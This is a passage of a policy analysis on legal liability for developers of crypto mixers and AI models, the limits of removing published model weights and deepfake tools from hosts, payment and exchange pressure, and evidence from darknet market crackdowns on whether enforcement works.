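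The Dutch judges and Willett nearly contradict each other on whether the pools are mere tools, but Willett asked whether anybody owns the pools today, while the Dutch court asked who had chosen to build them without any safeguards. A developer can be responsible for that choice even after giving up control.

Pertsev has appealed. According to *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, an article from the DeFi Education Fund, which advocates for such developers, the court had not set a hearing date by mid-2026, and the moderator of a panel on the case hoped for one in 2027. Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, compares the conviction to raiding a carmaker's office because a robber escaped in one of its cars. She also asks whether a programmer should be held responsible forever for code that nobody can change.

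The second point is stronger, and it would apply well to somebody who published the code once and then left. But Pertsev worked on the project for two more years after the pools became unchangeable, and the court says each of his additions in that time hid users better.

### Roman Storm's split verdict

American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions on North Korea, and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Semenov has not faced trial. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two charges, which carry up to 20 years each.

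Prosecutors concentrated on what the founders still controlled after 2020. The founders ran the website that most people used, helped set up the relayer registry, and held TORN tokens that gained value as the mixer became popular. In 2022 they added a filter to the website that blocked addresses on the sanctions list, but prosecutors called it superficial because users could move their money to a new address first. The defense replied that Storm never held anyone's money and had no agreement with the hackers.

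The name of the charge is misleading because a license would not have been a defense to the part that went to trial. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the part based on Storm's failure to register the business with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's bureau for financial crime. They kept the accusation that Storm conspired to transmit money while knowing that some of it came from crime.

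Jurors don't give reasons, so the verdict can be read in more than one way. They may have accepted that Storm knew about the stolen money but doubted that Storm meant to help the thieves. As of October 2026, the judge had scheduled a retrial on the two undecided charges for April 2027 and had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal. If the judge grants it, the single conviction may also be overturned.

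### The guilty pleas in the Samourai Wallet case

Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill ran Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin program with a built-in mixer. As with Tornado Cash, users kept the keys to their own money. But the mixer depended on a server that Rodriguez and Hill operated, which grouped users into rounds and coordinated their payments. When police arrested the developers in April 2024 and seized their servers, the mixer stopped working.

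Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to transmit money that they knew came from crime, and prosecutors dropped a more serious laundering charge. The court sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four. They had collected more than $6 million in fees. The evidence of intent was also much clearer than in Storm's case, since Rodriguez had described mixing as money laundering for bitcoin in a private message, and Hill had recommended the service on a darknet forum.

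Because of the pleas, no court had to decide whether people who never hold their customers' money can be money transmitters. FinCEN staff had told prosecutors in 2023 that Samourai probably didn't meet the bureau's definition. Prosecutors charged the two developers anyway, and the defense didn't learn of the staff's opinion until 2025.

### Control, knowledge, intent and fees

Control over customers' money and control over the system both matter, but public debate often confuses them. FinCEN's 2019 guidance treats a person who accepts and passes on cryptocurrency as a money transmitter, but not a person who merely supplies anonymizing software. But the judge in Storm's case, Katherine Polk Failla, ruled in 2024 that the criminal statute doesn't require control over the funds. Most crimes don't formally require control over the system either, but developers who can switch off a website or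 server will find it much harder to say that they couldn't have done anything.

Anyone who runs a cryptocurrency mixer knows in general that thieves use mixers. Prosecutors have a much stronger case if they can show that a developer learned of a particular theft, or received a victim's plea for help, and carried on as before.

The two legal systems differ most on intent. The Dutch court needed to find only that Pertsev knew about the risk of laundering and accepted it. To prove a money-laundering conspiracy, American prosecutors must show that the defendant agreed to take part in laundering, so general knowledge of abuse shouldn't be enough.

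**Fees** help show that a project is a business and that its developers made money from criminal customers. Samourai's fees were direct evidence of both. The Tornado Cash pools charge no fees, so prosecutors had to argue that the founders profited through their tokens.

### Groups without a legal form

Prosecutors bring criminal cases against individuals, but a regulator may want to fine a whole project. American courts have begun to allow such fines even when the project has no company behind it.

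In 2021, the founders of bZeroX, a company behind a trading protocol, handed control of the protocol to a group that became the Ooki DAO and told users that this would protect it from regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined the founders $250,000 and sued the DAO itself. The agency served the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post on its forum, and the judge also ordered it to serve the founders as token holders. Nobody appeared in court to defend the case. In June 2023, the judge held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people with a common purpose, and could therefore be sued like a person. The judge ordered the DAO to pay about $644,000 and shut down its website.

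Because the DAO didn't defend itself, other judges may give the decision little weight. The commission counted everyone who had voted with their tokens as a member of the DAO. One of its own commissioners objected that this would punish people for taking part in governance while sparing those who had only invested.

Defendants with lawyers contested a lawsuit over Lido DAO, which helps people earn rewards on their ether. An investor who had lost money on the DAO's tokens sued it and four investment firms. In November 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed against three of the firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, as possible partners in a general partnership. Under California law, people who run a business together for profit can become partners without meaning to. The judge dismissed the claims against the fourth firm because the lawsuit didn't say enough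 about its role in running the DAO. The ruling came early in the case and assumed the investor's allegations were true, so it did not establish that anyone was a partner.

Each partner can owe the whole of a partnership's debts, so a regulator that could identify one wealthy investor in an AI project might collect a fine without learning who the other members were. Small token holders who never vote seem fairly safe under either theory.

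### Encouraging a crime and publishing code

The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in 2005. Grokster and another company distributed file-sharing software, which people mostly used to copy music and films illegally. The companies couldn't see or stop individual transfers, and the software also had lawful uses. The court still held unanimously that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable for the resulting infringement.

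The court inferred that aim from the companies' efforts to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that courts had shut down, their failure to try to filter out illegal copies, and their advertising income, which rose as copying increased. The court added that the lack of a filter would not be enough without other evidence of intent. That is nearly the reverse of the Dutch court's reasoning about Pertsev. *Grokster* is a copyright case, so it doesn't define any crime, but it is a good guide to the evidence American judges find persuasive.

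Developers also argue that publishing code is speech. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann over PGP under export rules that treated strong encryption as a weapon. In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which made the rules look absurd because Americans could freely export books. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges, so no court ruled on it.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and sued over the requirement to get a license first. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing system was unconstitutional. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so the decision, though famous, does not bind other courts. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

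Later decisions gave code more limited protection. In 2001 an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order barring a website from posting it, because the order targeted what the program did and not any ideas it expressed. Model weights would probably get even less protection, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and nobody can read billions of weights. But researchers do publish weights to share results, and a law requiring approval to publish them would look a lot like the licensing system that Bernstein challenged.

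### The American retreat and the cases that continue

The Trump administration has become more lenient toward developers of mixers. In April 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to stop targeting mixers for what their users do or for unintentional breaches of regulations. That August, two weeks after Storm's conviction, a senior Justice Department official said writing code without ill intent is not a crime. The official added that the department would not bring new charges of this kind over software that is truly decentralized and never gives a third party control of users' money.

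FinCEN (2026) withdrew two proposed rules in October. One would have required financial institutions to file special reports on transactions connected with mixers, and the other would have required them to keep records of certain payments to wallets that users control themselves. The bureau cited the administration's deregulatory agenda and the need for rules that are "fit-for-purpose". Neither proposal had taken effect, so the withdrawal did not legalize anything.

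Prosecutions have continued despite the policy change. Rodriguez and Hill were sentenced after it, prosecutors are preparing to try Storm again, and an appeals court upheld the Bitcoin Fog conviction in September 2026, as Law360 reported. These cases all began under earlier administrations, so they are weak evidence of how many new ones to expect. The memo also doesn't change the law, so a later administration could withdraw it and charge people for what they did while it was in force, if the time limit for prosecution had not passed.

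Supporters of prosecution argue that mixers benefit thieves and North Korea's weapons program, and that developers shouldn't escape responsibility by deliberately giving up control. Developers answer that they need to know in advance what is illegal, and that privacy software also protects people from criminals and repressive governments. Their complaint about unclear law is hard to dismiss when FinCEN and the prosecutors in the Samourai case disagreed about what the law meant. The complaint is less convincing from developers who kept running a service and earning money from it after they learned of specific thefts.

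### Applying the tests to AI developers

In the mixer cases, laundering was already a crime, and prosecutors only had to connect the developers to it. Training or publishing a model, however, is legal almost everywhere. The EU, California and New York punish violations of their AI laws with fines, not prison. The Sanders–Casar bill would create serious criminal offenses, but Congress has not passed it. For now, a prosecutor would have to start with an ordinary crime committed with the model, such as fraud or hacking, and show that the developer meant to help.

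| Role | What the state would need to prove | AI law that supplies the offense | What no court has decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protocol author | The author meant the training software to help with a particular crime | None | Whether publishing a general training method could ever be enough |
| Coordinator | For a fine, that the person developed and released a covered model; for a crime, that they knew of it and meant to help | EU AI Act; California's and New York's laws above 10²⁶ FLOP (fines only) | Whether running the program that scores or admits contributors makes someone a developer |
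| Chip contributor | The person knew what the model was for and supplied computing power to help | None, unless the contributor counts as a joint developer | Whether contributors share responsibility for the finished model |
| Token holder | The person helped to run the project as a business, usually by voting | None directly; partnership law might pass on the project's fines | Whether an AI project's token holders are partners |
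| Publisher of weights | For a fine, that the person is the provider; for a crime, that they encouraged or meant to assist it | EU AI Act; the state laws if the publisher also trained the model (fines only) | Whether weights are protected speech, and whether publishers answer for later misuse |

Coordinators are the most exposed to liability, because most training runs still need an operator. Pluralis Research's Authorizer admits machines and assigns them work, much as Samourai's server organized its users. If a court ordered Pluralis to stop a run, the company could hardly claim that it had no control. The author of a training method is the least exposed and resembles the software suppliers that FinCEN's guidance exempts.

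Published weights, like the mixer's pools, cannot be recalled. But a pool moves money whenever someone sends it a valid request, so the Dutch court could say that the mixer itself did the laundering. A model that helps with a fraud only produces text, and a person still has to decide to deceive the victim. That makes it harder to treat the model's developer as the one who committed the crime.

Suppose a pseudonymous developer removes the safety training from an open-weights model and publishes the result, and a stranger uses it to write scam emails. If the developer described the model neutrally and never heard of the scam, an American prosecutor would have a very weak case. The case would be much stronger if the developer had advertised the model to scammers, charged them for it, or helped one of them improve it. A Dutch prosecutor could try to argue that the developer knowingly accepted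 a significant chance of fraud, but would still have to link the developer to the fraud itself.

If other courts applied the Dutch court's demand for built-in safeguards to AI and required those safeguards to work, the demand would amount to a ban on publishing capable models. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't monitor or block users the way a company running the model on its own servers can, and a short fine-tuning run can remove whatever safeguards the model came with. A ban may be the right policy for the most dangerous models, but legislators should make that decision openly instead of leaving it to a criminal court.

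Legislators can also avoid the problem of intent by making the tool itself illegal. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offense of making, possessing or supplying an image generator adapted to produce child abuse imagery. Under such a law, prosecutors don't have to find a user who committed another crime or prove that the developer wanted to help. This works when a tool has practically no lawful use, which is rarely true of a language model.

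## Removing published models and cutting off services and payments

Nobody can recall published weights, but a state can press the sites where most people look for models to take them down, and make large models harder to run and less profitable to build. The best evidence on what this achieves comes from tools that make sexual images of real people, because model hosts, payment companies and legislators have all acted against them since 2025. Those measures made the tools harder to find, but people who knew where to look could still get them.

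### How torrents keep a model available

BitTorrent distributes large files without a central server. Software cuts a file into pieces and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, for each one. Anyone who has the list of hashes can collect pieces from many strangers' computers, check them, and pass them on. A computer that offers a complete copy is a seeder. Downloaders find seeders through a tracker, which is a server that lists their addresses, or through a directory that the participants' computers maintain. If a court closes one tracker, people can use another to find the same file.

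In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to some websites, but the weights stayed easy to find. Torrents also have ordinary uses, and the French company Mistral has released several of its own models that way.

Some sites now make torrents of models in advance, in case the main host removes them. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* listed more than 669,000 eligible models in September 2026, but few people were seeding them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765-gigabyte model, had one seeder, and none of the popular models listed on the front page had more than nine.

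Nobody can download a torrent that has no seeders, according to a warning on llama.garden, a similar index. If each seeder is online half the time, a model with one seeder is available half the time, but a model with seven independent seeders is available over 99% of the time. A single seeder with a typical home connection would need about 28 hours to send 765 gigabytes to one person.

In *LibreAGI*, Park (2026) describes a members-only torrent site that tries to solve this problem. Members earn four times the usual credit for seeding a model that has only one copy left. The site also publishes the data that others would need to rebuild the network if it closed. At the end of November 2026 it had 33 models, 23 of them altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Park found all the original repositories still on Hugging Face, so the archive had not yet needed to replace a missing model.

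A popular model would almost certainly remain available after its removal from Hugging Face, because thousands of people already have copies and could share them over BitTorrent. A fine-tuned model with only a few dozen downloads could well disappear.

### DVD software and gun files

Courts have tried to remove published files before. DeCSS, the DVD-unlocking program in the 2001 New York case, appeared online in October 1999. People who objected to the film studios' lawsuits printed the code on T-shirts, rewrote it as a poem and encoded it in a prime number. In 2004, a California appeals court lifted an order against another publisher in a separate case because the program had spread too widely to count as a trade secret.

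The film studios did much better against companies. 321 Studios sold DVD-copying software until a federal judge ordered it to stop in February 2004, and the company closed that August. RealNetworks lost a similar case in 2009. Court orders kept DVD copying out of shops and well-known products, but anyone willing to search a little could still copy DVDs with free programs.

The record on gun files is similar. In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed published plans for the Liberator, a mostly plastic, 3D-printable pistol. Within days the State Department ordered the group to take them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times and copied them to file-sharing sites. When the group republished its files in 2018 after a legal settlement, a federal judge in Seattle blocked the publication within days. Export rules have restricted posting such files openly since 2020,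 but the Liberator plans are still available.

In both cases the courts could control a named publisher and the businesses that wanted to operate legally, but the courts had little effect on the file after its first few days online. An order against a model would therefore need to be issued very quickly or target something other than the file.

### What model hosts take down

Hugging Face bans models designed to break into computers or write malicious code, and sexual content made without consent, but it has enforced these bans inconsistently. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site had more than 6,500 models in July whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. In early October it took down one that its developer had marketed for "offensive cyber". It left up other models by the same developer and similarly marketed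 models by other people, and did not explain the difference. When reporters sent it links to celebrity deepfake models, it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

Labeling, which warns visitors but leaves the file available, has also been incomplete. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored language models on the site, of which 1,916 (about 17%) carried a label for adult content.

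Hugging Face has far more control over Spaces, which are small applications that let visitors use a model in their browser without downloading it. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the models behind nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces with a computer-generated picture of a person, and seven undressed the person on request. Only 3% of the Spaces they audited checked their output for such images. They also ran their own image-editing Spaces, which had no sexual branding and recorded requests but never produced a picture. Of the 1,081 requests received in a week, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor, which amounts to roughly 50 attempts to create child abuse imagery.

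A letter posted on the site of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) raised the undressing tests with the company that July. In August, AI Forensics, the nonprofit behind the audit, built a prototype that automatically found Spaces that could make these images. A host that runs the application can switch it off for everyone at once, which is much easier than recalling downloads.

### Payment pressure on Civitai

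Civitai is a site for sharing image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted nearly 35,000 deepfake models, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since late 2022. Most of the celebrity models on the site were adapters, small add-on files that make a general image model imitate one person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that 33,804 of 221,304 items on the site, about 15%, imitated real people.

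Under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai tightened its content rules in April 2025 and banned models of real people in May. Years of criticism had not stopped it from hosting them. It deleted at least 50,000 of these models, according to data from Wagner and Cetinic reported in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Civitai lost its card processing anyway and turned to cryptocurrency. A payment company has the most influence over a site while it is threatening to leave. After it leaves, the site has less reason to meet further demands, though Civitai kept its ban.

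By July 2025, users had uploaded about a tenth of the deleted models, more than 5,000, to Hugging Face. The uploads had names such as "Test model", so searching the site for a celebrity's name found nothing. To find a particular model, a person had to know about a separate index the archivists had built. The ban therefore made the models harder to come across by accident, which probably matters more for a curious teenager than for a committed abuser.

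404 Media found the copies by looking up the deleted files' hashes in that index. Hugging Face could have used the same index to block exact copies automatically. Hash matching misses altered files, but it requires few resources and almost never flags the wrong file.

### How many models came back

Two later studies suggest that removal did little, though neither measures its effect well. *Monet* (2026) counted image models made for harmful services and found a rapid move to a less moderated archive site right after Civitai's April rules. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. But Civitai announced its ban on depicting real people only during May, so the May count is weak evidence of the ban's effect.

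Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected links shared on a 4chan board where users request sexual images of people they know or admire. They found 1,451 explicitly sexual models, nearly all shared through one archive site. The original host had deleted 63% of the models on that archive at least once, and all of those were still downloadable. Because the researchers could count only models with working links, the 63% is not the share of deleted models that survive. Measuring that share would require starting from a list of deleted models, such as the 50,000 from Civitai, and checking how many are still downloadable.

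The most detailed count of uncensored language models comes from the security firm 10a Labs. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. One developer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies, more than nine each, while the other models average fewer than two.

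Garcia and colleagues conclude that removing an original model hardly reduces supply, because the copies stay up. They see more promise in targeting the accounts that make the copies, since three of them produced 52% of the total. One of the three, which had 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. This was the best natural test of their idea, but they report only that the account's models persist elsewhere, not how many.

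Replacing a deleted model has also become easier. After a tool released in late 2025 automated the removal of safeguards, the number of new uncensored models rose from about 89 to 338 a month. A host that deleted every existing copy would soon have new uncensored models to remove.

Convenience matters a lot to developers who build software on uncensored models. Of 1,643 applications that use these models, 43% mention Ollama, a program with its own model library, and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Growth in the number of applications tracked the development of Ollama's library more closely than the number of new models. Removing uncensored models from such a library would probably deter casual developers from using them, but not determined ones.

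### Laws against abusive images and the tools that make them

AI-made child abuse imagery is the clearest test of what the law can do here, because almost nobody defends the tools built to make it. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill includes an offense for such tools, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Because the offense covers possession, police can use it against someone who has a copy of a model years after its removal. It doesn't cover general image models that could produce such images but haven't been adapted to do so.

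Prosecutions so far have mostly concerned abuse images. In October 2024 a British court sentenced a man to 18 years for offenses that included making and selling such images with the help of AI. After police caught the operator of a site that distributed AI-made images, an international operation led by Denmark identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 by February 2025. The operator's customer records gave police far more names than they could have found by searching for copies of a model.

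American law is less settled. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed on constitutional grounds a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-made images of children at home, but let charges of producing and distributing them continue. The government appealed.

For adults, the main American law is the Take It Down Act of May 2025. It makes publishing intimate images of someone, including AI-made ones, without consent a federal crime, with up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty applies to images and videos, and a model that can generate them isn't itself a picture of anyone, so a victim probably can't use the act to make a host delete the model.

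MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed on May 5, 2025, a week after the House passed the act. It said a critical service provider had cut it off. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) uses activity in other pornographic sections of three other sites to estimate how many deepfake posts each site would have had without the closure and the new law. The actual number was higher on all three, by about 740 posts a week on one site, 100 on another and 3,300 on 4chan's request board. MrDeepfakes had averaged only about 130 posts a week over seven years, so migration by its users can't easily explain the whole increase.

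The study is better evidence about the effects of the closure and the prospect of a law than about enforcement. It ended in September 2025, eight months before the 48-hour duty began, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign that the sites were taking anything down. The increase on the site that gained 740 posts a week started in March, before either event.

Authorities have closed some commercial services. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites in August 2024, and by mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California. American officials seized several deepfake sites in 2026. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on undressing apps that covers systems designed to make such images and systems without reasonable safeguards against them. The ban takes effect on December 2, so there are no results yet.

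### Running a model as a point of action

People who download a model still need a computer that can run it. The memory this takes is roughly:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Compressing a model to 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter usually reduces its quality only slightly. The table shows the memory needed for the weights alone at that precision.

| Model size | Memory | Hardware that can hold it |
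| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 72 billion (Covenant-72B) | 36 GB | Two high-end gaming cards |
| 405 billion (largest Llama 3.1) | About 200 GB | Three H100s |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Seven H100s |

People can run the larger models from ordinary computer memory instead, but much more slowly. Most people who want to use the strongest open models therefore rent chips or pay a company to run the model. These companies have customers, bank accounts and web addresses. Venice.ai, for instance, openly sells access to uncensored models and commissioned one of its own. A regulator could contact such a company directly, which it can't do with a torrent. It could also go to the company's cloud supplier, where the identity checks discussed for training would apply equally well.

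App stores can also restrict access, because they decide which programs most phones can easily install. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported finding 55 undressing apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Both companies then removed some of them. Their rules already banned such apps, so they could have acted sooner if they had checked more carefully.

Control over running the software weakens as models shrink, and it offers no chokepoint for models that people can run on their own hardware at home. Of the uncensored models and copies that Garcia and colleagues counted, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a gaming graphics card. Cui and colleagues report that a leading image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and a leading video model needs 24, so the models used for the abuse described above mostly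 run on consumer hardware.

Peer-to-peer networks such as Petals can run and fine-tune large models, but slowly, because every token must pass through the volunteers' machines in order. If ten computers share a model and each step takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes half a second and a thousand-token answer takes over eight minutes. The volunteers who hold the first layers may also be able to reconstruct what the user wrote, which is a serious drawback for a criminal. For now, these networks weaken control over large models only modestly. Cheaper memory and better small models seem likely to weaken it more.

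### Tokens, exchanges and stablecoins

Suppose a contributor to a training network spends $50 an hour on chips and earns tokens worth $60. If the token price falls by 20%, those tokens are worth $48 and the contributor loses money. A state that can lower the token price can therefore drive out the people who take part for profit, without learning who they are.

The quickest way to cut off funding to a project that relies on a crypto token is to get exchanges to stop trading the token. In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple, the company behind a token called XRP, for selling unregistered securities. Coinbase and other American exchanges suspended trading in XRP within weeks, and its price fell by more than half before any court had ruled. In 2023 a judge rejected part of the SEC's case, holding that Ripple's sales through exchanges had not broken securities law, and Coinbase listed the token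 again.

The effect of cutting off services may not last. Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide transaction details, lost about a third of its value in February 2024 when Binance said it would stop listing the coin. By mid-2025 Monero had traded at more than twice its price before the announcement.

Securities law fits training networks poorly. American courts ask whether people invested money in a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's efforts. That may describe someone who buys a network's tokens as a bet on its developers, but it is a much weaker match for a contributor who earns tokens by running chips. In March 2025, SEC staff said that securities law generally doesn't cover a comparable activity, Bitcoin-style mining.

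Issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, can freeze them at any address, as Circle did after the Tornado Cash sanctions. A 2025 American law requires issuers to be able to carry out lawful freezing orders. A freeze could trap a project's savings or a contributor's earnings once these are converted to stablecoins. It doesn't stop payments in a network's own token, such as Bittensor's, which has no comparable issuer.

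Sanctions could cut a foreign developer or company off from American exchanges, cloud firms and customers. They are little use against a project run by Americans, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most US sanctions, applies only where a foreign country or national has an interest in the property or transaction. The act also exempts "informational materials", and a publisher of free model weights could argue that the weights qualify.

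From July 10, 2027, EU rules will bar exchanges and other cryptocurrency companies from keeping anonymous accounts or handling coins designed to hide transactions. Contributors who sell their tokens through a European company will have to identify themselves. Most large exchanges already require this, so the rules will mainly affect the smaller ones that don't. People may still hold tokens in wallets they control and trade them directly with each other.

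None of these controls work on people who don't need the money. The archivists who saved Civitai's models worked for free, and so do most people who publish fine-tuned models.

### What removal costs lawful users

Models without safeguards have real uses. In July 2026 an attacker using an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company tried to analyze the logs with commercial models, but their safety rules blocked the requests. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Garcia and colleagues classified 25% of the applications they found as explicitly malicious and 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve malicious or legitimate purposes. A host that deleted every uncensored model to stop the malicious applications would also cut off many of the ambiguous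 ones.

Simple filters increase the risk of removing lawful models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched search terms linked to abusive imagery, but one of the terms was "realistic", which could also match lawful models. The Take It Down Act creates a similar risk for images because platforms have 48 hours to decide and face penalties for leaving an illegal image up, but not for removing a lawful one in good faith.

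Cutting off payments is the least precise of these measures. In July 2025 the games site itch.io hid all of its adult games from search, including many that broke no law, after pressure from its payment processors. A developer who loses income this way cannot appeal to a judge and may never learn which rule was involved. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face adds to the concern because it puts the leading designer of AI chips in charge of the main site for sharing models. Nvidia, or a government acting through it, could restrict access to both.

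Well-meant rules can also hurt researchers. Testing whether an image model can produce child abuse imagery may itself be a crime. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting approved developers and child-protection groups run such tests. Any law of this kind should, it seems, obviously include such an exemption.

The case for removal is strongest for adapters that imitate a particular private person and for tools built to abuse children. These have almost no lawful use, hosts can often recognize them from their descriptions or hashes, and delaying access to them may spare someone harm. The case is weaker for general language models without safeguards. Alan Woodward, a security expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, concedes that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves but objects to mass distribution. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to strip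 safeguards, says he feels "a bit torn". A reasonable compromise would be for hosts to remove models that their developers market for crime, give reasons, and let the developers appeal. Hugging Face's policy already bans such models, so it would mostly need to apply its own rules consistently.

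## Judging whether enforcement reduced the activity

An agency can count its arrests and model takedowns, but neither count shows whether the banned activity became less common. Researchers have studied this question most carefully for darknet drug markets. Closing a market usually reduced trade for a few weeks or months, and then buyers and sellers regrouped elsewhere. People who share published models would probably recover at least as easily, but a group that trains large new models might not.

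### What a good evaluation needs

In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed several darknet markets in Operation Onymous. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, report that the operation led to 17 arrests and the seizure of more than $1.3 million in bitcoin, cash, drugs and precious metals. Silk Road alone sold about $300,000 of goods a day in early 2013, so the seizure was worth a little over four days of one market's trade. The number of arrests can also rise simply because there are more offenders.

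To learn whether trade fell, an evaluator has to measure it before and after the operation and estimate what would have happened otherwise. The usual method is to compare the targeted market with a similar one that police left alone:

effect = change at the targeted market − change at the comparison market

Suppose weekly sales fall from 1,000 to 800 at the targeted market and rise from 1,000 to 1,100 at a comparison market. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimated effect of 300 fewer sales. But if the 100 extra sales came from customers who had left the targeted market, total trade fell by only 100, and the estimate is three times the actual reduction. The evaluator therefore has to measure how many sales move between markets, and continue long enough to see whether trade recovers.

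Illegal sales are hard to measure. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, estimated them from the feedback that many markets required buyers to leave. They copied the pages of 35 markets 1,908 times in total, analyzed 16 of the markets, and counted each piece of feedback as one sale at the listed price. They discarded some absurd prices, because sellers who ran out of stock sometimes raised a price to millions of dollars instead of deleting the listing.

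They also estimated how much feedback they had missed. If one visit to a site finds M pieces of feedback, a later visit finds n from the same period, and m appear in both, the estimated total is:

total = n × M ÷ m

With 600 pieces of feedback found on the first visit, 500 on the second and 300 on both, the total is about 1,000. A single visit to the Agora market typically found less than half of its feedback.

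Counting listings is much easier but can mislead badly. On Evolution, another large market, average daily sales per listing fell from about $85 in early July 2014 to $19 in September as new sellers arrived. AI regulators should expect the same problem if they count models on a hosting site, because most may have hardly any users.

### After Silk Road and Operation Onymous

Police closed Silk Road in October 2013. Soska and Christin found that by late January 2014, the remaining markets together sold far more than Silk Road had. They have no data for the weeks around the closure, so they can't say how far trade initially fell. Fraud and theft among the criminals also hurt the markets. After a large theft from Silk Road 2, the successor site, its sales dropped until April.

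Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied five large markets from January 2014 to March 2015. Operation Onymous closed three of them: Silk Road 2, Cloud-Nine and Hydra (unrelated to the later Russian market of that name). Sales then fell for about nine weeks, even on Agora and Evolution, which the police had not closed. Sales later rose to about twice their earlier level. Prices didn't rise, although economists often expect enforcement to work like a tax that sellers pass on to their customers.

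The two researchers also tried to follow individual dealers. Of those who had sold only on the closed markets, 8% were selling on Agora or Evolution 12 weeks later, compared with 81% of those who had sold only on the surviving markets. Many of the missing dealers may have quit, but others could have changed their names, moved to smaller markets or sold drugs offline. The surviving markets still had enough sellers for trade to recover.

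Soska and Christin found a weaker recovery, with sales returning within weeks to more than half their earlier level. They measured sales in dollars, while Décary-Hétu and Giommoni counted pieces of feedback, and both studies had patchy data for early 2015. Neither study had a proper comparison group, and the markets had been growing fast. Sales might have more than doubled without the police operation, so even a full recovery wouldn't prove that the operation had no lasting effect.

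*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* covers more markets, 39 in all, and compares the number of vendors with its earlier trend. It reports a drop of 627 vendors after Operation Onymous and 910 after Evolution's operators closed the site in March 2015 and stole their customers' money. Evolution was the largest market at the time, which biases the comparison somewhat against the police, but the result suggests that losing money to a trusted site can drive sellers away at least as effectively as a raid.

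Jason Chan and colleagues used a better design in *Shedding Light on the Dark* (2024), comparing Silk Road 2 with Agora and Evolution after news that American participants had been arrested. According to INFORMS's *Data Dampens Drug Trade on the Dark Web*, transactions per vendor fell by 39% and the number of remaining vendors by 56%. Small vendors and those selling more dangerous drugs were the most deterred.

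This is good evidence that the arrests hurt Silk Road 2, but weaker evidence that total trade fell, because Silk Road 2 users could have moved to the comparison markets. *From Darknets to Light* reports that after police closed Silk Road 2 later that year, monthly transactions per vendor rose on two other markets, as one would expect if some buyers had moved there.

### How quickly users regroup

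The largest study of displacement uses payment data instead of feedback. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) followed bitcoin payments involving 31 markets between 2011 and 2019 and examined 24 closures. Total trade recovered within nine days on average. Five days after a closure, the number of regular users trading on other markets was 85% of the number who would normally have returned to the closed market.

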